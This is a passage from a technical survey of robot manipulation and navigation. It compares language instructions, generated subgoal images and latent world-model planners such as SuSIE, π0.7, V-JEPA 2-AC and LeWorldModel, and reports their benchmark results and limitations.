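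*Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2021) represents each image and caption as a probability distribution instead of a single point. A vague sentence could then cover a wide region that contains many precise images. The method was designed for searching image collections. A robot using it would still have to choose one outcome from the region.

Some instructions don't correspond to any image pair. Myers and colleagues give the example "pour the water slowly", which has the same first and last images as pouring it fast. Instructions that describe a change also make it harder to know when to stop. "Move the pan to the left" gives the same vector before and after the robot moves the pan, and GRIF's policy sees only the current frame, so it may have no sign that the task is finished. Myers and He did see policies complete the right task and then begin another, which they attributed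 to weak grounding.

### What later policies kept

*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) kept the shared goal space and the contrastive loss, but went back to matching instructions with the goal image alone. It added a second contrastive loss that makes each state's vector similar to those of later states in the same recording. This was meant to help the robot combine familiar steps into longer tasks. The table shows averages over 13 tasks on a real arm.

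| Policy | Instructions | Goal images |
|---|---|---|
| With the loss across time | 78% | 72% |
| Without it | 20% | 18% |
| Trained on one kind of goal only | 31% | 28% |

The paper labels the middle row "GRIF", although this version isn't given the starting image. It did worse than policies trained on a single kind of goal, so a shared space did not help by itself here. Labels were plentiful this time, with 72,000 for just over 50,000 recordings, which removes much of the original reason for sharing. Many of the scores come from few trials, but the improvement from the loss across time is too large to attribute to chance.

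Some navigation robots also use a single policy that accepts several kinds of goal. *OmniVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that takes a target position, a goal image, an instruction or a combination of these. *FloVerse* (2026) randomly hides some kinds of goal during training so that the planner learns to work with whichever it gets. It also encodes a goal image together with the current camera view, much as GRIF pairs the goal with a starting image. A policy that accepts several kinds of goal may still be inaccurate with any one of them. When *Less Is More* (2026) gave OmniVLA only target positions, the policy avoided obstacles well but reached the goal much less often than a specialised model. The specialised model has 32 million parameters, while the model OmniVLA builds on has about 7 billion. OmniVLA's lower success rate may be partly because it learned to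 predict eight waypoints even when the goal was fewer than eight waypoints away.

Many manipulation policies no longer use goal images. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), VLAs typically learn from large sets of demonstrations in which every recording has an instruction, so they have less need for goal images as a substitute. *CogACT2* (2026), a typical recent example, by default takes three current camera images, one image from a second earlier and an instruction. It passes every image and word vector to the part that produces actions, without compressing the request into a single $z$.

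Labelling every recording with an instruction doesn't ensure that a policy uses the instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and tested it on 24 simulated tasks. The VLA succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the version that received instructions. The difference was small because the scene usually showed which task to do.

Policies that still use both forms now tend to keep them separate. *π0.7* puts the instruction and images of the near future in different parts of one prompt, so neither has to match the other and each can keep details that the other lacks. The prompt can also include the desired speed, which covers some of the requests that GRIF could not represent. Only 25% of training examples include future images. The model learns much faster from these examples, since it only has to work out which action leads from the present frame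 to the future one. In 30% of them, training also removes the instruction for the current step, so the policy learns to act from the image without it.

Fang and colleagues added goal images to existing VLAs, representing the goal as a change, as GRIF does. Their method subtracts the features of the current frame from those of the goal image and feeds the difference to the policy alongside the instruction. The difference updates as the robot moves, whereas GRIF's vector stays fixed throughout the task.

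## Turning an instruction into a goal image

GRIF gave sentences and pictures a shared set of vectors. Another way to join the two forms is to draw the picture that the sentence describes. A generative model takes the current camera image $o$ and the instruction $\ell$ and produces an image $\hat g$ of the scene as it should look later. A controller that accepts goal images then pursues the drawing:

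$$\hat g \sim p(g \mid o, \ell), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid o, \hat g).$$

Given the instruction "put the mug on the plate", the generator edits the photograph of the table to show the mug on the plate. The user only types a sentence, which answers Cui and colleagues' objection that someone must do the task before photographing the result.

The two models can also learn from different data. The generator needs captioned videos, but they don't have to include robot actions or even show a robot. The controller needs robot recordings, which can be uncaptioned because hindsight relabelling supplies the goals. A policy that maps instructions straight to actions can learn only from captioned robot recordings.

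### From simulated pucks to edited photographs

An early version built on Nair and colleagues' work on imagined goals, in which a robot practised on randomly drawn goal vectors. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) kept the image encoder and the goal-reaching policy and added a network that picks the goal vector based on an instruction. The method, called Instruction-Following with Imagined Goals, represents each goal with six numbers. The policy takes these numbers directly, though a decoder can turn them into a picture for people to look at.

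The new network learned by trial and error in a simulation where an arm pushes pucks around a table. Its reward depended on the distance between the pucks and the positions specified by the instruction, so training required access to those positions. Each instruction consisted of three symbols, such as "green puck, north, blue puck". With one puck and a landmark, the method succeeded in 18.3% of trials, compared with 7.4% for a policy that mapped the image and instruction straight to actions. With two pucks, the figures were 32.2% and 9.4%. A direct policy given the pucks' true positions reached 31.3% in the two-puck task, too small a difference to show which method was better. Kanu and colleagues suspected that the goal-reaching policy was the bottleneck.

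Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, generated a whole video instead of one image. Their system, UniPi, uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The instruction and the current camera frame guide this process. A second, smaller network estimates the action that would lead from each frame of the video to the next, and the robot then carries out these actions.

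In a simulation of painting and arranging blocks, UniPi's video model was trained on 200,000 examples, with 30% of the instructions held back for testing. On these new instructions, UniPi succeeded in 60.1% of simple placements and 46.1% of placements relative to another block, while the best comparison policies reached 13.2% and 9.6%. Giving the video model the current frame during training raised success on simple placements with familiar instructions from 13.2% to 52.4%.

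*Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) describes SuSIE, which generates an image of only the next subgoal. SuSIE starts from InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits photographs according to written requests. Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 45,000 captioned robot recordings and 75,000 clips of people handling objects. Given one frame and the caption, the model learns to produce a slightly later frame, near enough for the policy to reach but far enough ahead to show progress. The policy learns to reach such nearby frames from 60,000 robot recordings and never receives the instruction. At run time, it tries to reach one generated image for a set number of steps before the model produces the next.

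The table shows average success on a real arm in three scenes. The first was familiar from training. The second had a new background and a slippery plastic bell pepper, and the third had a new table surface and several new objects. RT-2-X is a VLA with 55 billion parameters that was trained on far more robot data.

| What guides the robot | Familiar scene | Bell pepper | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
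| Instruction, same policy design | 63% | 20% | 18% |
| Instruction, RT-2-X | 43% | 0% | 75% |
| Photograph of the finished task | 83% | 5% | 78% |
| SuSIE's generated subgoals | 87% | 50% | 88% |

The drawings even worked better than a real photograph of the finished task. But a drawing could show an earlier moment, with the gripper posed to grasp the pepper. The comparison is therefore evidence that nearby goals work better than distant ones, as is Sakib and colleagues' success with frames taken 20 steps ahead in a recording. It doesn't show that drawings work better than photographs of the same moment.

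SuSIE also did well on CALVIN, a simulated desk where a robot must follow five instructions in a row. In a room not seen in training, it completed the first instruction in 87% of attempts and all five in 26%, compared with 67% and 6% for the instruction-only policy. It completed an average of 2.69 instructions per attempt. *GR-MG* (2024) raised that average to 4.04. Its policy receives the instruction as well as the generated image, and its image generator also receives an estimate of how much of the task is done.

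### How π0.7 produces its subgoals

In April 2026, the US start-up Physical Intelligence released *π0.7*, which adopts SuSIE's approach on a much larger scale. Its policy has about 5 billion parameters. Its image generator has 14 billion and starts from BAGEL, an existing model that can interpret, edit and generate images. Half of BAGEL's parameters process the instruction and the meaning of the input images, and the other half generate new images.

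Physical Intelligence calls this generator a world model, but this report has used that term for models that take a candidate action as input and predict its result. The generator takes an instruction instead, so it can generate an image of what success might look like but can't predict where a particular movement would lead.

Each training example comes from a recorded episode that people have cut into short segments, each labelled with a subtask such as "pick up the peeler". The generator receives images from three cameras at some moment in the segment, along with the subtask and labels for the episode's speed and quality. It learns to produce what the same cameras saw at the end of the segment. The team found that carelessly placed cuts between segments made the generated images noticeably worse. They also trained the generator on first-person videos of people and public image-editing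 data so that it would keep its broader knowledge.

At run time the parts work together as follows.

1. A high-level policy, or a person coaching the robot, turns a request like "clean the kitchen" into the next subtask.
2. The generator takes the subtask and the current camera images and draws three subgoal images. The main view mostly shows where objects should end up, while the wrist views show how the grippers should hold them.
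3. The policy receives the drawings together with the current images, the request and the subtask, and outputs 50 actions.
4. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 of these and the policy computes the next batch.
5. When the subtask changes, or after four seconds, the generator starts on new images. The robot keeps moving toward the old ones until they are ready.

The policy has to work with generated images of uneven quality. In training, a quarter of its real subgoal images came from the end of a segment and the rest from a random moment up to four seconds ahead. The team also replaced many real images with generated ones so that the policy would learn to act on images with the generator's typical flaws.

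### What the images add to the words

π0.7 can run with or without subgoal images, so the team could compare the two directly. The paper plots the results as bars without giving their values, but describes them in words.

| Test | Effect of adding generated images |
|---|---|
| Unusual references, such as "the object I would use to eat soup" | Further improvement |
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge | Critical for success |
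| Folding laundry on a robot with no folding data | Significant improvement |
| New kitchen tasks with step-by-step coaching | Improvement |
| Short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan | About the same |

The fridge test is revealing because the robot data contained only the opposite task, taking food from the fridge to the microwave. A policy trained on such data tends to repeat the familiar movement whatever the instruction. The generator, trained on general images and video, could apparently produce an image of the reversed task, which gave the policy a goal that conflicted with the movement it had learned.

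In the laundry test, the images had to show how to hold the cloth, which would be hard to put into words. Most of the folding data came from small, light arms, and none came from the two large industrial arms being tested, which need a different grip. The team believes that the generator transferred the task by drawing how the larger arms would hold the cloth. With generated images, the robot earned 85.6% of the available points for folding a shirt and succeeded completely in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, remotely controlling the same arms to fold a shirt for the first time, scored 90.9% and 80.6% on the same measures. The robot's scores are the only ones printed for the version with images, and they measure the whole system rather than the images' contribution.

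*π0.7* explains the gains by arguing that generated images often "more clearly disambiguate the objective" than an instruction does. The results are consistent with this, but the gains could also come from the knowledge of the model that generates the images, which is almost three times the size of the policy. That knowledge might also help as text. StellaVLA, described earlier, performed only slightly worse with detailed text in place of pictures. Separating the two explanations would require having the same generator describe the next step in words and training the policy to use those descriptions.

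It is also unclear how new the kitchen tasks were. Physical Intelligence writes in its announcement of π0.7 that the robot made a reasonable attempt at loading a sweet potato into an air fryer from a single command but didn't finish, and did much better with coaching. The company found only two of its own recordings involving an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that in the public footage, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the test. Physical Intelligence concedes in the paper that with so much data, nobody can be sure which tasks are new.

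### A goal image that stays half-finished

The generator in π0.7 receives its subtask as text. *CoT-WAM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text with a continuous plan, which can in principle carry details that a short phrase would lose. It joins a vision-language model to a world-action model, a network that learns to predict future video and robot actions together.

The vision-language model takes the camera image and the instruction, followed by eight extra tokens whose content it learns to fill in. The resulting eight vectors are the plan. The video part of the world-action model uses the plan to predict a goal image of the scene at the end of the next short stretch of movement. The action part uses both the plan and the goal image.

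Without further constraints, the eight vectors that make up the plan need not carry any meaning, so training adds two requirements. The vision-language model must reproduce the task description, or the next subtask, using only the plan and not the original instruction. The video part must predict the goal image from the plan and the current frame. The next stage freezes the vision-language model and trains the rest to produce actions.

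CoT-WAM saves time by stopping halfway through generating the goal image. Its action part receives an even blend of goal image and noise. The action part can use this blend because half of its training examples had noise added to the goal. Other systems predict only the goal's features and never generate an image.

The table compares versions of the system on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, where the scenes and wording differ from training. CoT-WAM builds on Fast-WAM, a world-action model.

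| Version | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-WAM | 99.00% | 78.60% |
| Without the goal image | 97.80% | 73.65% |
| Without the vision-language model | 98.00% | 68.65% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.60% | 51.50% |

The goal image helps, but CoT-WAM keeps most of its improvement over Fast-WAM on LIBERO-Plus without it. The vision-language model matters about twice as much. On two real tasks, sorting produce and wiping a table, CoT-WAM succeeded in 61.3% of trials and Fast-WAM in 47.5%. These trials compared only the complete systems, so the evidence for the goal image itself comes from simulation.

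### When the drawing is wrong

A generator can produce an image that doesn't match the instruction. For UniPi's videos of real scenes, Du and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether the last frame showed the task completed. It classified 77.1% of the videos as successful, or 72.6% when the video model had no pretraining on internet data. No robot acted on these videos, so the figures measure only the videos themselves. If the classifier was right about the remaining 23%, even a controller that followed those videos perfectly would have failed the task.

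The picture may also contain things that don't exist. Du and colleagues warn that their model may invent objects or movements when the camera can't see the whole scene. If a robot has to fetch a mug from a closed cupboard, the generator must guess what the cupboard looks like inside. When Black and colleagues trained SuSIE's generator without the clips of people, it invented background items and misread tasks more often. Success fell from 50% to 30% in the bell pepper scene and from 88% to 80% in the scene with new objects. They had expected a larger drop from the generated images, and concluded that the policy mostly attends to the gripper and the target object.

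Not every controller shares that policy's tolerance. If the generated image shows the sponge 10 cm to the left of where it lies, a planner that subtracts image features may push it there. The generator has then over-specified the task again, with details that come from neither the user nor the scene.

Some generated images show a sensible result that the robot can't reach. Black and colleagues trained their generator and policy separately, so the generator produces images as if the policy could do anything shown in the recordings. Training π0.7's policy on generated images helps it deal with visual flaws, but doesn't by itself stop the generator from producing an image of a grasp the policy can't perform. One safeguard would be to check whether the goal is reachable before the robot acts. Hu and colleagues' planner did something similar with photographs, keeping the robot still when the goal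 image showed a banana that wasn't on the table.

Generating goal images also takes time. UniPi could take a minute to produce a realistic video, although an early attempt at a faster version was 16 times as fast. π0.7 needs 1.25 seconds to generate its three images on four high-end graphics processors in parallel, while the policy itself takes at most 0.127 seconds on one. Most of the company's robots receive 50 commands a second, so a robot executes about 62 commands while it waits for new images. If the subtask doesn't change, the robot may be following goal images based on camera images that are more than five seconds old. This matters much more when an object is moving, such as a mug rolling toward the edge of a table, than when it is still.

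### Who settles what the sentence left open

A goal image can't leave open where on the plate the mug goes or which way its handle points, so the generator has to choose. It has no more information about the user's wishes than the policy could have had. With $S^*$ again as the set of acceptable results,

$$p(S^* \mid o, \ell, \hat g) = p(S^* \mid o, \ell),$$

because the generator made $\hat g$ from the camera image, the instruction and random noise. An observer who already knew $o$ and $\ell$ would learn nothing about the user from the drawing. When a generated image disambiguates the objective, it makes one reading of the sentence clear to the policy, and that reading may not be the user's.

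When an instruction leaves out a detail, the generator's choice is usually better than a random one because it was trained on images of how people tend to arrange things. Suppose 80% of the mugs in its training data have their handles to the right, and it draws them in the same proportion. A user who wants the handle on the right gets a suitable image 80% of the time without asking, but a left-handed user who wants it on the left gets one only 20% of the time and may not know to specify the side. A policy that follows instructions directly also picks up such habits from its data, but a goal image makes the choice visible before the robot carries it out.

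The user could therefore check the drawing and correct it. Du and colleagues count this as an advantage of planning in video, which people can inspect more easily than a list of joint movements. They also steered UniPi toward an intermediate image to make it move one particular block. Checking is practical for a single picture of the finished table, but much less so for π0.7, which may produce new subgoals every few seconds, or for CoT-WAM, whose goal image is still half noise when the robot uses it.

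The generator also determines which parts of the instruction the images preserve. A single generated image of the final scene, like any goal image, loses a condition such as "carry the mug upright". A series of subgoals can preserve the order of steps, and a full video can show the mug staying upright. SuSIE's policy receives only the generated images, so it lacks any information they omit. GR-MG and π0.7 avoid this by also giving the policy the text of the instruction, although the policy must still have learned to follow it.

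### Drawing again as the scene changes

Many of these worries may matter less if the system can replace its goal image as it works, because then no single image has to be right. If the mug slips, the next image starts from the mug's new position. Replanning gives a planner the same advantage. To save computation, the robot in UniPi's experiments executed each plan to the end without looking again. SuSIE draws a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, and Black and colleagues expect that drawing subgoals more often would make it more robust, though this would take more computation.

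A fixed schedule can replace a subgoal before the robot reaches it or keep it too long afterward. *Incorporating Task Progress Knowledge for Subgoal Generation in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tracks the robot's progress and uses it to determine when to request the next image. *PRIME W0* (2026) instead gives its policy both the predicted image and the current camera frame, which keeps the robot's actions based on the actual scene.

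Redrawing works best against errors that vary from one picture to the next, such as an invented object or a badly drawn gripper. It helps less when the generator misinterprets the instruction. A generator that takes "the mug on the left" to mean the robot's left will probably do so again four seconds later. By then the robot may already be holding the wrong mug, and the new picture will be based on that scene.

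Fresh drawings can also be inconsistent. If two identical mugs stand on the table and the generator picks one at random each time, the probability that five drawings in a row show the same mug as the target is only $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. In practice the robot's own movement should make the drawings more consistent, because a picture with the gripper already close to one mug suggests that mug as the target. The first drawing then strongly influences which mug the robot takes, even though the user didn't specify one.

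## Latent world models that plan toward a goal image

SuSIE and π0.7 give their generated images to a policy. A latent planner can also pursue a goal image by searching for actions whose predicted outcome has features similar to those of the image. These planners improved quickly between 2024 and 2026, but nearly all still need to be given a goal image.

### From pixels to features

A planner that predicts pixels has to generate images for every action sequence it considers. Many details in those images are unpredictable and irrelevant to the task. *V-JEPA 2* gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A network trained to predict pixels must try to predict these details, while one trained to predict an encoder's features can ignore whatever the encoder leaves out.

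Before DINO-WM, latent world models usually learned their features by reconstructing images or predicting rewards. Zhou and colleagues doubted that reconstruction preserves the information a task needs, and objected that rewards tie the model to particular tasks. They therefore used DINOv2's pretrained features and trained only a predictor, training it to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual features of the next frame. Planning got worse when they also trained the predictor to reconstruct pixels.

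The planner succeeded in 90% of block-pushing trials when it used a separate vector for each patch of the image, but in only 44% when it used a single DINO vector for the whole image, presumably because the single vector loses spatial detail. The two did about equally well in a simple maze. Even with patch vectors, the planner succeeded in only 34% of trials with blocks of unfamiliar shapes.

DINO-WM worked only in simulation, and its training data had to include the robot's actions. That requirement rules out most internet video, which doesn't record motor commands.

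### How Meta trained V-JEPA 2-AC

Meta's team dealt with the missing actions by training in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video without action data. The team hid parts of each video and trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters and a small predictor to fill in the features of the hidden parts. This training can collapse, meaning the encoder gives every video the same features, which makes prediction trivial. To prevent this, the team took the target features from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the training error couldn't adjust directly.

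In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"). They trained it on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people remotely control a Franka robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts, and the team used no labels for the task or for whether an attempt succeeded.

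Each training clip lasts four seconds and has 16 frames. Seven numbers per frame give the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and an action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The encoder turns a frame into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. This gives 360,448 numbers in total, nearly twice the frame's 196,608 colour values, so the advantage of features here must come from something other than having fewer numbers to predict.

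The predictor $P$ learns by minimising the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\|\hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\|_1 \;+\; \|P(a_{1:2};\, s_1, z_1)-z_3\|_1.$$

Here $z_k$ is the features of frame $k$, $\hat z_k$ is their prediction, $s_k$ is the gripper's state, $a_k$ is the action, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums absolute differences. In the first term, known as teacher forcing, the predictor always uses the real features of the frames so far. In the second, the rollout loss, it predicts two steps ahead, using its first prediction as input for the second. A planner also has to build on its own predictions because it has no real future frames, and training with the rollout loss reduces the build-up of errors.

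To plan, the system encodes the goal image as $z_g$ and looks for the actions that minimise

$$\|P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1.$$

This is the same sum of absolute differences as in the earlier toy example, but with 360,448 features instead of three. The planner searches with the cross-entropy method and replans after every action. Meta's team limited each action to a movement of about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in the training data.

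The cost can be useful even when it is lowest at the wrong distance. For one reaching task, the team computed it for a range of gripper movements. The correct movement was 10 cm, but the cost was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. A robot that replans after every action can take another step, and in three reaching tests the gripper ended within 4 cm of its goal.

### Tests on two robot arms

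Meta's team tested the model on Franka arms in two labs, neither of which appears in Droid. Each arm had one uncalibrated camera. The team compared the model with the Octo policy, fine-tuned on Droid. The table shows success rates averaged over both labs, with ten trials per task in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
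| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Reach while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings before the fine-tuning, while V-JEPA 2-AC had learned from about 23,000. A planner can therefore do well with little robot data, but the comparison doesn't show how much of V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage came from planning rather than from its encoder, which was trained on a million hours of video.

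The second comparison kept the planning method but replaced V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video diffusion model that Meta's team fine-tuned on Droid to predict the effects of actions. On the same graphics processor, choosing one action took 4 minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. The planner looked only one action ahead with either model. In the second lab, Cosmos reached the right position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC completed pick-and-place in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

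The difference in speed per candidate is larger than the difference in planning times, because V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and Cosmos only 80. V-JEPA 2-AC took about 2 milliseconds per candidate, and Cosmos took about 300. With fewer candidates, the Cosmos planner also searched less thoroughly, which may explain some of its failures. Evaluating as many candidates with Cosmos would have taken about 40 minutes per action.

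### Three photographs for one task

The pick-and-place results depended on giving the robot two subgoal images as well as the final one. The first image showed the object in the gripper, the second showed it near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The robot pursued the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching whether or not it had reached the subgoal. Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2*, the project's public page, lists pick-and-place among the tasks the model accomplishes from goal images but doesn't mention the subgoals.

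These images supply much of the plan, because they show that the robot must grasp the object before moving it and what a suitable grasp looks like. They also strengthen Cui and colleagues' objection, because the user now has to photograph the robot halfway through a task it hasn't yet done.

The robot succeeded more often at moving the box than at grasping it alone, even though moving the box includes grasping it. The two tests used different goal images, so their success rates don't measure successive stages of one task.

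*V-JEPA 2* reports three limitations, the first of which is sensitivity to camera position. An action such as "10 cm to the left" is relative to the robot's base, which is often out of view, so the model has to infer the directions from the image. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout.

Long tasks are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step had only ten possible actions, an 18-step pick-and-place task would have $10^{18}$ possible plans.

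The last limitation is that these models need goal images. Meta's team writes that language may be a more natural way to state goals outside the lab, and that aligning these world models with language models would be a step towards "more general task specification via natural language". In the same paper, the team connects the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model that answers questions about videos, but that system doesn't choose the robot's actions.

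### Planning at two timescales

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested a V-JEPA 2-AC planner without the extra photographs. Given only the final image, the planner failed in all 100 pick-and-place trials, even though it now looked up to six steps ahead. With a hand-made image of the grasp as a subgoal, it succeeded in 80% of trials with both the cup and the box. The world model could therefore predict the necessary movements well enough, but the planner's search failed to find them from the final image alone.

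The search fails because the robot must first move away from what the goal image shows. Suppose the cost is 8 at the start, 10 when the gripper reaches the mug, 9 when it lifts the mug and 2 when the mug is on the plate. If the planning horizon ends before the last stage, the planner will keep the robot at the start.

The proposed system, HWM, adds a second world model that predicts in larger jumps of up to four seconds. A small network compresses all the robot's movements within a jump into four numbers, called a macro-action. The high-level planner searches for macro-actions whose predicted outcome matches the goal image. It passes the features predicted after the first jump to the original planner as a subgoal, and both planners replan at every step. In the invented example, the high-level planner can compare the 8 directly with the 2, skipping the 10 and the 9 in between.

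| Planner and goal | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level, final image only | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Two levels, final image only | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| One level, hand-made subgoal | 80% | 80% | – |

HWM thus recovers most of the benefit of the hand-made subgoals. Its subgoals are predicted results of movements, unlike the images SuSIE generates. The low-level planner still couldn't reach some of them, especially when the macro-actions had more than four numbers. With fewer numbers, the high-level planner often couldn't find a valid plan at all.

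The same experiment included π0.5, a VLA, which received language instructions instead of goal images. It succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box, although it was trained on far more data. As in most of the earlier comparisons, the two systems differ in too many ways for the results to show which form of goal is better.

*FF-JEPA* (2026) trains a separate network on demonstration videos without action labels to predict the features of the next subgoal. An existing world model then plans toward those features. The method needs no goal image at run time, but it does need demonstrations of each kind of task.

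### Training the encoder for planning

DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 weren't designed for planning, so their features may emphasise the wrong things. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained the encoder and the predictor together from recordings of the task environment. This brings back the danger of collapse. Their remedy was to add a single term to the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z).$$

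SIGReg projects a batch of feature vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder if the values along any direction don't follow a bell curve. An encoder that gave every image the same features would get a large penalty. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, is the only setting that needs careful tuning, while an earlier method of this kind had six.

LeWorldModel represents an image with 192 numbers, while DINO-WM uses tens of thousands. It has 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours, and plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks with goals only 25 steps away, and they list short planning horizons as a limitation.

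*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces SIGReg with two other training signals. One is inverse dynamics, in which a small network predicts the robot's action from the features before and after it. The other requires the measured physical state, such as an object's position and speed, to be predictable from the features. Planning still uses only images. The table compares success rates on the same four tasks.

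| Model | Two rooms | Two-jointed arm | Block pushing | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| Inverse dynamics only | 94% | 63% | 83% | 85% |
| Inverse dynamics and physical state | 100% | 85% | 98% | 87% |

Adding the physical state improved the result on every task, by 2 to 22 percentage points. A simulator provides this information directly. A real arm measures its own joints, but someone would have to track the mug separately. Even if the features contain the mug's position, the planning objective may give it too little weight, as Sakib and colleagues found in Meta-World.

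*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) improved the search as well as the features. Its model learns to propose actions and to predict their results, so the planner starts from plausible candidates instead of random ones. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, this raised average success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on goals 100 steps away. Planning was 32 times as fast as with the cross-entropy method.

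### What the encoder throws away

Learned features can leave out what the user cares about. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a simulated table on which a small disc has to push small objects into coloured zones. LeWorldModel solved 98% of trials on the usual block-pushing task but only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. Neither the disc nor the objects could be located from its features.

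The disc rarely hits anything in SLIM, so random actions change only 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% in the block-pushing task. An encoder that ignores the disc and the objects therefore makes only slightly worse predictions. SIGReg forces the features to vary, but they need not vary with the disc or the objects. Doubling the size of the objects didn't help. When Strohm and colleagues made the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster, so that more of the image changed, the same method succeeded in 53% of trials.

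Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised success on the original version of SLIM from 0.3% to 34.8%, because the loss made the encoder retain information about what the robot was doing. When the researchers shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the images, the benefit disappeared. Most of the improvement came from moving the disc itself to a zone, which succeeded in 99% of trials. Pushes that required steering succeeded in only 16% of trials, and the hardest ones never succeeded.

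Subgoals helped here too. With images of three stages of the push instead of only the last, success rose from 27% to 62% on straight pushes and from 16% to 55% on steered ones.

Discarding some of the information in a goal image can help a planner. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) extended LeWorldModel to several levels, each with its own encoder and each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the upper levels kept the robot's position but lost much of its leg pose, because the legs moved too quickly to predict far in advance. If the goal image showed one leg raised, the top-level planner could largely ignore it. This reduces over-specification without anyone having to draw a mask.

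Planning with three levels raised success in the maze from 18% to 73%. A version that planned at the same three timescales but used one set of features for all three reached a little over half that rate. Scoring plans by the top level's features without the chain of subgoals gave 22%, so the system needed both separate features for each level and the chain of subgoals.

On a table, though, the upper levels would keep the sponge whether or not the user cares about it, because a sponge that lies still is easy to predict. In the simulated manipulation tasks, where parts of the scene changed at more similar speeds, the upper levels discarded little. The evidence from real robots is also limited, because the researchers evaluated H-JEPA's plans on Droid recordings without running them on an arm.

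### Goals outside the camera's view

The models above predict a single future for each action sequence, which is a problem when the camera can't see the place the robot is heading for. A model that has usually found the fridge on the right may predict one there even if it is on the left. EpicWorldModel, the October 2026 system from the earlier fridge test, scores each candidate on several sampled futures, $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_N$, by minimising

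$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\hat z_i - z_g\|^2 - \beta\,U,$$

where $U$ measures how much the futures differ and $\beta$ sets the size of the exploration bonus.

In a large simulated maze with a restricted view, this raised success from 64.5% with LeWorldModel to 86%. Giving LeWorldModel 20 times as many candidates raised its success to only 74%. In the kitchen test with the fridge, LeWorldModel reached the goal in 45% of 60 episodes. Predicting several futures raised this to 72%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 80%, so most of the gain came from representing the uncertainty.

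All these tests still used an image as the goal. Feng and colleagues write that this "can be restrictive", since people more naturally describe many real tasks in words. They leave language goals to future work, as Meta's team did sixteen months earlier.

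## What a latent world model needs before it can take an instruction

The case that latent planners lack something essential for following instructions, rather than a routine piece of engineering, rests on four premises:

1. A planner needs a cost that compares an imagined future with the goal.
2. Features learned from video alone have no defined distance to a sentence.
3. Connecting the video encoder to a language model that answers questions doesn't supply such a distance.
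4. The instruction should change which future the planner prefers, but not what it predicts an action will cause.

The claims that the model needs a cost function and that instruction is separate from prediction are well supported. The claims about video features and question answering are true only with qualifications, which suggest ways to solve the problem.

### The need for a cost

The cross-entropy method uses the cost only to sort candidates, so doubling every cost, or taking its square root, would leave the plan unchanged. For an instruction $\ell$, the planner therefore needs only a function $C(\hat z, \ell)$ that ranks better futures ahead of worse ones, which doesn't have to be a distance. A planner like LeWAM, which refines its candidates by following the gradient of the cost, also needs the cost to change smoothly with the predicted features.

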